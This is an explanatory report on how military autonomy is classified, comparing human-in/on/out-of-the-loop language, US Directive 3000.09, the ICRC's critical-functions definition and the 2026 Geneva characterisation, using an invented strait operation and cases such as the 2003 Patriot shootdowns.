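# How military autonomy is classified by function, from single engagements to the command of forces

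## What is being classified: functions, authority and a worked example

Military autonomy is the performance of military tasks by machines without human input while the task is under way. These tasks range from steering an aircraft to choosing a target, and may extend to deciding where a fleet should go. Armed forces, lawyers and engineers have drawn up many schemes for classifying autonomy, some to write rules and others to specify equipment. For roughly a decade the international debate dealt mostly with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Since 2023, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the debate has also covered military AI for targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Schemes designed around weapons are harder to apply to these wider uses. Deciding a single attack is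 a different function from deciding where forces go and for what purpose, and a given scheme may not distinguish between them.

### Function and platform

Everyday labels such as "autonomous drone" and "unmanned ship" attach autonomy to a vehicle. Specialists call the vehicle that carries a weapon the platform. *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* uses SIPRI's example of a combat aircraft and its missiles.

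A platform's label is a poor guide to who makes which decisions. An aircraft can take off, follow its route, avoid other traffic and land with nobody at the controls, while a human operator watches the camera feed and makes every decision to fire. A destroyer with a crew of 300 is "manned", but it may carry a gun that detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles without human input.

Classification therefore works better by function. A function is a task or decision within an operation, such as navigating, detecting an object, choosing a target or assigning units. A machine is autonomous in a given function if it receives no human input while performing it, so any description of a system as autonomous needs to name the function. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) sorts existing capabilities under mobility, targeting, intelligence, interoperability (working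 with other machines or with people) and health management (a system's monitoring of its own condition). The self-flying aircraft above would have autonomy in mobility but none in targeting. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, instead describes autonomy as itself a function, which designers can add to a weapons system. The difference matters little in practice, since both usages treat autonomy as something a system may have in one respect and lack in another.

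A weapon can be autonomous without being sophisticated. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and that some classifications include landmines. A simple pressure mine explodes with no human input and no software, though it performs only that one function.

### Decision-support systems

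Much military software releases no weapon and moves no vehicle. One kind is the decision-support system, which informs or recommends military decisions. Blanchard and Bruun divide its functions into description (for instance, filtering incoming reports and flagging the relevant ones), prediction (for instance, forecasting enemy troop movements) and prescription (recommending an action).

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a launcher can attack it directly, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that this distinction can become less clear in practice, because people tend to over-rely on automated advice and a reviewer may become a passive approver. The term "decision support" therefore describes the software's formal role in a procedure, not how much influence it has.

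Decision support is also a very broad category. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that the useful question is whether particular military systems are acceptable, and that nobody can answer it for AI in general. It separates decision support from weapons, and within decision support it separates processing intelligence from nominating targets. Blanchard and Bruun limit their comparison to targeting, and mention logistics, maintenance, conflict forecasting and wargaming only as other uses. Their findings are therefore much more relevant to software that proposes what to strike than to software that proposes which ships should guard which waters, although both are "decision support".

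### Levels of war, echelons and two kinds of authority

Military writers commonly divide war into three levels. The strategic level concerns a country's aims and the military means it commits to them. At the operational level, commanders plan campaigns and major operations, deciding which forces go where, in what order and for what purpose. The tactical level covers battles and single engagements. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner et al., 2025) reports that commanders see promise in AI especially at the operational level, where they have to combine a great deal of information quickly. A classification limited to single engagements would therefore omit much of what commanders want AI for.

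An echelon is a level in the chain of command, from a single crew up to a theatre headquarters. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the US operational chain as running from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commanders. These are the four-star officers who conduct operations with forces from several services. In the air force, the echelons below them include a theatre air commander, an air task force and a wing. Echelons often line up with levels of war, but the two measure different things. For example, a single crew is at the bottom of the chain but may cause a strategic crisis if it sinks a neutral tanker by mistake.

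Two kinds of authority recur at these echelons. Authority over an engagement is the power to decide to attack a particular target now, while authority over forces is the power to assign units, objectives and priorities. "Authority over forces" is a working term modelled on a concept in US joint doctrine, the guidance shared by the US military services.

That concept is operational control. Its official definition is in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* lists the December 2025 edition as current. An older Army course text, *Joint Staff Organization*, describes operational control as the authority to organise and use commands and forces, assign tasks, set goals and give the direction that the mission needs. By itself it confers no authority over logistics, discipline, internal organisation or unit training. These matters fall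 largely under administrative control, which the Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines as authority "in respect to administration and support". The statutory basis is the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, which gives a combatant commander the functions of directing, organising and employing the forces in the command, and of assigning command functions to subordinates.

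Tactical control is narrower than operational control. U.S. Army reference text limits it to "detailed direction and control of movements or maneuvers within the operational area", as far as the assigned mission or task requires. A commander with tactical control can direct the application of force within that task but cannot change how the force is organised. The U.S. Army's *Understanding OPCON* describes tactical control as a subset of operational control, so a commander with operational control also has tactical control and can delegate either within the command.

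The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) shows how operational and tactical control work in practice. A joint force commander generally gives the officer who leads the air component operational control of the Air Force's own units, and tactical control of the joint air forces that the services make available for tasking. That officer can regroup Air Force squadrons and give them new objectives. The officer can also direct the sorties of a Navy squadron that is under tactical control only, but cannot reorganise it.

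Both terms describe authority over units, which is different from authority over an engagement. Tactical control comes closer to the latter because it covers the application of force. A pilot with permission to fire on a launcher, by contrast, decides about one target and need not command anyone.

This report uses "authority over forces" for machines instead of "operational control" because doctrine treats control as something a commander holds. The same Air Force publication states that the word refers to authority, not to the activity of directing forces. When a radar aircraft directs fighters towards a target, its crew is doing "battle management", and control stays with a commander. Software that directed ships and squadrons would presumably also be performing the activity while a commander formally kept the authority. "Authority over forces" covers the decision itself, so one can ask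 what part of it a machine performs and what part a human keeps, whoever signs the order. A smaller reason is that the U.S. Air Force concedes operational and tactical control may be too broad or too narrow to describe what a subordinate commander needs in a degraded environment.

### The strait example

The frameworks are easier to compare when applied to the same operation, so this section uses an invented example. Merchant ships pass through a narrow strait, and a hostile force on one shore has mobile missile launchers. The operation involves five decisions.

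- A: A commander decides to keep the strait open and assigns forces to it.
- B: Software at the headquarters ranks forty candidate targets and pairs each with a weapon.
- C: Twelve drones divide a search area among themselves, and redivide it after losing two of their number.
- D: One drone selects a missile launcher and strikes it.
- E: A warship's gun fires on an incoming missile while a sailor supervises.

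| Decision | Main function | Echelon | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Setting an objective and assigning forces | Senior headquarters | Over forces |
| B | Ranking targets and matching weapons to them | Headquarters staff | None formally: the software recommends |
| C | Allocating search sectors | A group of drones | Over the group's movements, within a fixed task |
| D | Selecting and attacking a target | A single drone | Over an engagement |
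| E | Detecting and firing on a threat | A single ship | Over an engagement, under supervision |

D and E are the familiar cases. Each concerns a particular target and falls within the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike. They differ in what the human does. The sailor in E is "on the loop", meaning the gun acts without waiting for the sailor, who watches and can stop it. In D, nobody has picked out that particular launcher before the drone attacks it.

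In A, as described, a human exercises authority over forces. A belongs in the set because a machine could take over part of the decision. Software might propose which frigates to withdraw from escort duty or, with more autonomy, order the withdrawal.

B is harder to classify. Formally it is decision support that produces forty separate suggestions about engagements. But its ranking also sets priorities, and pairing targets with weapons commits those weapons to one use over another. Who holds authority depends on how the staff use the same program. If they examine each pair and change a dozen, people still hold both kinds of authority. If they accept the whole list because they have no time to do otherwise, the software has in effect decided what the strike force will be used for that day.

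C is hard to classify for a different reason. Assigning units to areas sounds like command, and the drones do it without human input, but they cannot give up the search or decide that a different stretch of coast matters more. The U.S. Air Force draws a similar line for human subordinates, who may modify their tasks to meet the commander's intent while the superior keeps the authority to change the purpose of the mission. By that standard, C resembles a small piece of tactical control. The example also suggests that the number of units is a poor measure of command, since twelve drones that redraw their search sectors exercise less authority over forces than an officer with two ships who may choose to leave the strait undefended.

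### Two tests

Test 1 is whether the framework covers a system that directs forces but carries no weapon. Suppose software takes over assigning forces in A. It moves two frigates from escort duty to the strait, sends the drones to search the northern shore and gives the launchers priority over the enemy's radar stations. The software never fires a weapon, so a framework that defines its subject as a kind of weapon has no category for it, however much of the operation depends on it. B is a weaker version of the same case because the software there only makes recommendations.

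A framework that fails Test 1 is not necessarily defective. Drafters of a weapons treaty have good reason to leave out planning software, and engineers who built a scheme to grade aircraft did not intend it to describe a headquarters. The result shows only how far the framework can be applied beyond its original purpose.

Test 2 is whether a framework grades control of one engagement differently from control of many units when the human's position is held constant. That condition is needed because the human's position usually changes along with everything else. In the example as told, a person makes decision A and a machine makes decision D, so almost any scheme will classify them differently. Giving both decisions to machines, with the same officer in the same position, isolates the effect of the decision itself. In one case, the drone finds the launcher and waits for the officer's approval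 to strike. In the other, the headquarters software drafts the order that moves the frigates and waits for that officer's approval to send it. If a framework records only that a human must approve, the two cases get the same grade.

The test requires a different grade, but not necessarily a higher one for the larger force. A wrong strike kills people at once and nobody can reverse it, whereas a commander can recall two frigates from the wrong place if someone notices in time.

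## Human in, on and out of the loop, and the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known way to classify autonomous weapons is by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, like the sailor in decision E, it acts unless someone stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The US Department of Defense has its own categories in Directive 3000.09, but officials and campaigners often describe the policy in terms of the loop, which has led to a lasting misunderstanding of what it requires.

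### The three positions

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, classified robotic weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do both without a command, but an operator oversees them and can override them. Out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input.

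The terms were already in use by 2009. Singer's *In the Loop?* (2009) is an essay on the thousands of drones and ground robots that US forces had acquired since invading Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), as quoted by Human Rights Watch, forecast that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. Moral Machines (2009), a blog on machine ethics, objected that changing "in" to "on" only reinforced a shift that was already shrinking the human role.

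South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot is an in-the-loop weapon. It detects people in the Demilitarized Zone with heat and motion sensors and alerts a command centre. Soldiers there can speak to them before deciding whether to fire the robot's machine gun.

The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can operate with a human on the loop. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that an operator normally controls the gun directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track.

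Israel's Harpy is the usual example of an out-of-the-loop weapon. Part drone and part cruise missile, it flies to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys their source without anyone confirming the target. The roboticist Noel Sharkey complained to Human Rights Watch that the Harpy cannot tell an air-defence radar from a radar an enemy has placed on a school. A more recent candidate is Russia's V2U drone. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats it as the closest anyone has come to a drone that handles a whole mission by itself.

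These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. The Phalanx moves to a different label when a sailor changes its mode, and an engineering magazine reported that the SGR-1 also had an automatic mode.

The label also doesn't show how much the human can do. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, has a human in the loop because an operator must give the command to fire. But the operator has to decide almost at once for the interception to work. Human Rights Watch anticipated this problem and used "fully autonomous weapons" for both weapons with nobody in or on the loop and those whose human supervision is too limited to count. The term therefore depends partly on a judgement about the quality of supervision, which became important in 2026.

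### The categories of Directive 3000.09

According to the Congressional Research Service, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in November 2012, and the Department of Defense last updated it in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else itself, including tracking, identifying, timing the shot and homing in. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch, as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected.

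An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to let an operator end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched semi-autonomous weapons with "in the loop", supervised ones with "on the loop" and the remaining autonomous ones with "out of the loop". These categories correspond only approximately. A fire-and-forget missile is semi-autonomous, although its operator may be unable to recall it after launch. The Pentagon also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so a Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even when a sailor is ready to switch it off.

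Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific target group. The Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out a general class such as a model of tank. In the strait example, the drone in decision D would be semi-autonomous if an officer sent it after one battery of launchers that a patrol had photographed that morning. With the same hardware and software, it would be autonomous if its orders were to find and strike any launcher of that type.

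Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The definition does not settle whether the swarm may hunt them one by one as members of the original group. If it may, the software decides which tanks belonged to the formation, which is close to selecting targets.

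### Human judgment and senior review

The directive's central requirement is that both kinds of weapon be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the environment. The directive still does not specify whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet the standard, a question Human Rights Watch raised in 2013.

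Other provisions partly define the phrase. According to the Department of Defense, a weapon must complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input. Its interface must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch functions on and off. Those who authorise or operate the weapon must comply with the law of war and their rules of engagement. Horowitz summarises the standard as an informed human decision before the use of force, for which someone is accountable. The directive does not require the human to repeat that decision for each target.

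The directive does not require a human in the loop. The phrase does not appear in it, and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point before the 2023 revision. As early as 2013, Human Rights Watch credited the directive with a "basic requirement" that a human be in the loop for lethal decisions, although its briefing also described how officials could approve exceptions. Senior defence officials have since repeated the mistake. The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons, though the belief that it did was common inside the Pentagon. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

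The Pentagon directive requires a senior review for some autonomous weapons, rather than banning them, in addition to the checks that every weapon goes through. The review happens twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined the weapon. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially.

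Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles and vessels, or staffed installations, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and engage only objects, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects.

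Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements on testing and human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

The public record does not show whether the review has ever stopped or altered a weapon, so it is hard to judge how much it constrains anyone. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. After the directive was revised, officials indicated that reviews had begun but would not discuss particular weapons.

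### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq show how little a formal human decision can do to prevent mistakes. On 23 March 2003 a battery of the Patriot, a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after mistaking the jet for a ballistic missile.

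The British military's board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board also found the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radar missile too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working, and the battery did not yet have all its communications equipment, so the crew had a less complete picture of the airspace. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and recommended more operator involvement.

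The Tornado crew died after people at the Patriot battery had considered the target and decided to fire, so the engagement formally counts as human-in-the-loop. The same term applies to soldiers operating an SGR-1. But those soldiers can question the person in front of the robot, whereas the Patriot crew had a symbol on a screen, a minute to decide and little independent means of checking the machine's classification. More time would have helped only if it had brought better information. Several of the causes, including the identification failure and the classification criteria, were outside the Patriot crew's control.

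### The argument over loop language

Horowitz wants the Pentagon to stop describing human control of autonomous weapons in terms of loops. "In the loop" suggests continuous supervision of each weapon, which many existing weapons do not have. The phrase also blurs two decisions: at the operational level, a commander always authorises the use of force and sends units into the field, and at the tactical level, somebody launches a particular weapon. An official who promises a human in the loop may mean the commander, while listeners may think the promise covers every shot.

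One of Horowitz's examples is a future air-to-air missile used where the enemy jams communications. A commander authorises force, a pilot launches the missile, and the missile uses image-recognition software to find its target, with nobody able to call it back. Horowitz argues that the human decisions are the same as with today's radar-guided missiles, and that only the seeker has improved. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) uses the AMRAAM, one of those existing missiles, to make a similar complaint, that people who refer to "the loop" seldom specify which loop they mean.

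A harder example is a robotic aircraft ordered to attack enemy bombers. It would fly out, identify them and fire by itself, but the commander who approved the mission would remain responsible. Horowitz is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which he expects to need considerable oversight and a narrower mission because ground combat is more cluttered and varied. Nuclear weapons are the exception to the argument. The US explicitly committed in its 2022 policy to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use, and Horowitz finds that wording awkward but defensible.

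Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgment and responsibility instead. Many campaigners and some lawyers prefer "meaningful human control", which requires more of the human than a decision at the start. The US government has consistently opposed that phrase. Horowitz says it implies more supervision than even many precision-guided weapons receive.

DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) supports meaningful human control but argues that the loop concept, which worked for simpler systems, is no longer useful. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) argues that policymakers adopted "on the loop" to move people further away from systems, and that no position relative to a loop guarantees that a person can oversee a complex system. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, warned in an article cited by Human Rights Watch that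 an operator who merely rubber-stamps engagements provides no effective oversight.

The two camps agree that the loop is a poor description but disagree about whether a sound decision before launch is enough. Horowitz's case is convincing for a missile that flies for a minute towards aircraft the pilot already knows about. It is weaker for the robotic bomber-hunter, which may choose among targets the commander never saw, perhaps hours after the order. The directive's limits on time and area address part of that worry, but neither they nor the word "meaningful" sets a maximum time or area.

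### The 2026 memorandum and the Anthropic dispute

In 2026 these definitions became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It responded to the refusal in February and March with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions against the firm. One was to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security*. Anthropic sued, and a federal appeals court declined to block the designation.

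Part of the dispute was about terms. "Fully autonomous weapons" comes from the campaign literature and is not one of the directive's categories. A company that refuses to support such weapons might mean only those that no human supervises, but the Pentagon's term, "autonomous weapon system", also covers the supervised gun in decision E. Two parties could therefore agree on every fact about a weapon and still disagree about whether the company's restriction applies to it. A shared definition would not have ended the dispute, because the Pentagon also wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the two sides would still have disagreed about who sets the limits.

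President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but the memorandum does not prescribe new categories. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that observers largely saw the contract provision as a response to the Anthropic case.

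A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed update could weaken testing and human judgment. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by targeting recommendations from decision-support software. The current directive does not cover that software unless it is part of a weapon system.

No revised directive was publicly available as of 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force. In mid-October, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, still linked to it as the Pentagon's definition in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*.

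Horowitz and Kahn argue that the debate should focus on how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They define autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends on how humans choose to use it as well as on its technology. Weapons have had some autonomy for a long time. US aircraft in Vietnam dropped bombs that steered themselves onto bridges that humans had picked, and by the 1980s the Patriot and the Phalanx could detect and fire on threats faster than any person.

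Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and that the drone can execute an entire mission by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator still decides whether it attacks. The drone is therefore capable of more autonomy but operates as a semi-autonomous weapon, because its users have chosen to run it that way.

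A spectrum describes such cases better than a yes-or-no label, but rules need thresholds. The Pentagon has to decide whether a given drone requires senior review, and a company has to decide whether a contract exceeds the limits it has set. Horowitz and Kahn accept that policymakers need a framework for these decisions. Their measure is also limited to weapons. They place decision-support software at an earlier stage of an operation and state that it is not a weapon system.

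### The strait example and the two tests

| Decision | Loop position | Category under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| A: assigning forces to the strait | None while a human decides alone; in the loop if software drafts the order and waits for approval | Outside the directive |
| B: ranking forty targets | In the loop, however closely the staff read the list | Outside the directive, if the software is not part of a weapon system |
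| C: dividing the search area | Out of the loop, or on it if someone can halt the drones | None for this function; an armed drone's category depends on how it selects targets |
| D: striking a launcher | Out of the loop, or on it if someone can call off the strike | Autonomous, with senior review |
| E: firing on an incoming missile | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous, exempt from senior review |

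Loop positions can pass Test 1, which concerns unarmed systems that direct forces, because any decision can be classified by whether the machine waits for approval. But the Human Rights Watch definitions cover only robots that select targets and deliver force, so the software that moves the frigates in A has no position under them.

The Department of Defense directive fails Test 1 because it explicitly excludes unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. CSIS wants the revision to change this. It argues that the decision to strike is increasingly made in software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to drones, and that "autonomous weapon system" should include such software even when it runs far from any munition. This definition would cover B if the program began sending its pairings straight to the weapons. It might not cover A, because the software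 must still select and engage targets, and a program that only moved frigates would do neither. Elsewhere CSIS suggests covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would be much broader and might include the frigate order.

Both schemes fail Test 2, which keeps the human's position constant and changes only the decision. If the same officer must approve both the drone's strike and the software's frigate order, loop language labels both "in the loop". The directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous if the officer selects the launcher as its target, but would not classify the frigate order. It thus distinguishes a weapon from planning software but does not measure how much authority the software has over forces.

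The directive has one scale of scope, which runs from a single target through a specific group to a general class. It measures how loosely a human may describe a weapon's targets. On this scale, a drone that may strike any launcher on the northern shore is more autonomous than a hundred drones that each strike a launcher an officer has picked, even if software decided when all hundred took off and which part of the coast they left uncovered.

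## Critical functions: how the Red Cross and UN talks define autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon by two "critical functions", selecting targets and attacking them. A weapon that performs both without human intervention is autonomous, however simple its electronics. In September 2026 a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a similar description. Both texts are about weapons, so they don't apply to much of the strait operation.

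### The ICRC definition from 2014 to 2026

Governments had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons when the ICRC held its first expert meeting on them in March 2014. For that meeting, the ICRC classed as autonomous any weapon that could independently select and attack targets, and listed the critical functions as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A second meeting, in March 2016, focused on the critical functions. By then, the ICRC's working definition specified that "select" included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and that "attack" included neutralising or damaging it as well as destroying it. The ICRC made the definition broad enough to cover some weapons already in service, so that governments could study what made the use of those weapons acceptable.

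In May 2021 the ICRC described autonomous weapons by how a strike begins instead of listing tasks. After a person activates the weapon, it triggers a strike itself, using information from its sensors and a generalised "target profile". The ICRC also asked governments for new law that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, ban those that target people, and limit the rest.

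The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025) keeps the 2021 approach and uses the verbs "select and engage", where "engage" means to apply force. The March 2026 version adds an executive summary and editorial changes but does not change the definition.

### Selecting, engaging and the target profile

A target profile is a description that a weapon can compare with its sensor readings, such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. In decision D, an officer would load a profile of the launcher, set a search area and send the drone off. The drone's sensors would measure heat, shape and movement along the shore, and its software would compare each reading with the profile. If something matched closely enough, the drone would strike without anyone confirming the match.

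The officer has therefore chosen a description, and several objects may fit it, perhaps including a fuel lorry of the same length with a hot engine. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons differ from others in that the user cannot determine in advance what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

The ICRC counts even mines as autonomous weapons, since a pressure mine's target profile is a minimum weight. It also counts some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx, at least in their automatic modes.

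The ICRC's definition excludes autonomy in anything other than the critical functions. A weapon is not autonomous just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target someone has already picked. The chair of the Geneva group took the same position in 2021. The exclusion follows from the ICRC's concern about unknown targets, since an autopilot does not change what the user has decided to hit. *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* uses the example of a combat aircraft and its missiles. Under the ICRC's definition, if a pilot flies by hand and fires a missile that then finds its own target, the missile performs both critical functions and the aircraft performs neither.

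Armed forces have mostly kept autonomy in the critical functions within narrow limits. According to the ICRC, they generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places without civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in position, and a person supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the major exception. The supervised gun in decision E is more typical of current use than the drone in decision D. However, the ICRC sees armed forces moving towards more varied targets and settings.

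Target profiles work best for objects that are military by nature. They work badly for people, who may surrender or be wounded moments before a strike, and for a civilian building that soldiers have occupied, because its status depends on context. The ICRC concludes that, before launch, a commander must assess every strike the weapon could make in its whole area and period of operation. That is feasible only if the area is small, the period is short and the list of possible targets is limited.

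### The Geneva characterisation of 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain weapons. In 2023 its member states asked a group of governmental experts to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

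Its paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect without intervention by a human operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! blog post by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes the wording.

Before the group adopted the paragraph, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put several understandings on record. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he called the text a "working characterization" and said that everything in it depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's intended purpose or primary function. A gun designed to shoot down missiles would therefore seem to fit this characterization if it can also kill people. So would a drone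 that can carry out a whole attack by itself, even if its users always make it wait for permission.

The chair also explained that a system still falls within the characterisation if people have set only a category of targets in advance and the system determines which objects within it to engage. By contrast, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. This implies that a weapon restricted to such a group falls outside the characterisation. Directive 3000.09 draws almost the same line, so the difficulty of a formation that scatters before the weapon arrives probably applies to the Geneva characterisation too.

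The ICRC and Geneva texts differ in two ways. The ICRC does not require a weapon to be lethal, whereas Geneva delegates had argued about the word "lethal" for a decade, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes. The Geneva text also adds "identifying" to the list of functions, which may exclude the simplest mines because they react to weight and arguably do not identify anything.

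A weapon can fit the characterisation without being banned. At the September 2025 session, France argued for keeping the characterisation broad, and several delegations stressed that prohibitions belong in a different part of the text. This separation made a broad characterisation easier to accept.

The characterisation is not yet binding. Türkiye said for the record that the characterisation is descriptive, that the group's text creates no new legal obligations, and that references to human control do not require constant direct control of a weapon. When the chair presented the report a week later, Austria complained of last-minute deletions and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting.

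The report recommended that the review conference in November endorse its elements and decide how to continue. The conference did not open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from Russia and the United States.

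### Whether the machine selects

If the officer in decision D has specified the class of target (one type of launcher) and the area (20 kilometres of the northern shore), then arguably the officer selected the target and the drone only found it.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that nearly every definition relies on the word "select", but there is no authoritative account of what selecting involves. In ordinary use, it means choosing among alternatives by some criteria. Armed forces do this in many steps. NATO's political leaders first decide which kinds of target the staff may consider. The staff then research candidates, check that they are lawful and rank them. Before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list. An autonomous weapon takes over near the end. Sari expects that for the foreseeable future such weapons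 will do little more than match objects to a profile someone else has written, because a drone carries far less information and computing power than a headquarters.

In the broad sense, "selection" covers both the human's choice of a class of targets and the machine's discovery of a member of that class. The machine then does only part of the selecting, so no weapon that works from a human-written profile selects "without human intervention". In the narrow sense, "selection" means only the discovery, which the machine does alone, but the term then leaves out the human's contribution. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that definitions should specify how operator and machine divide the work.

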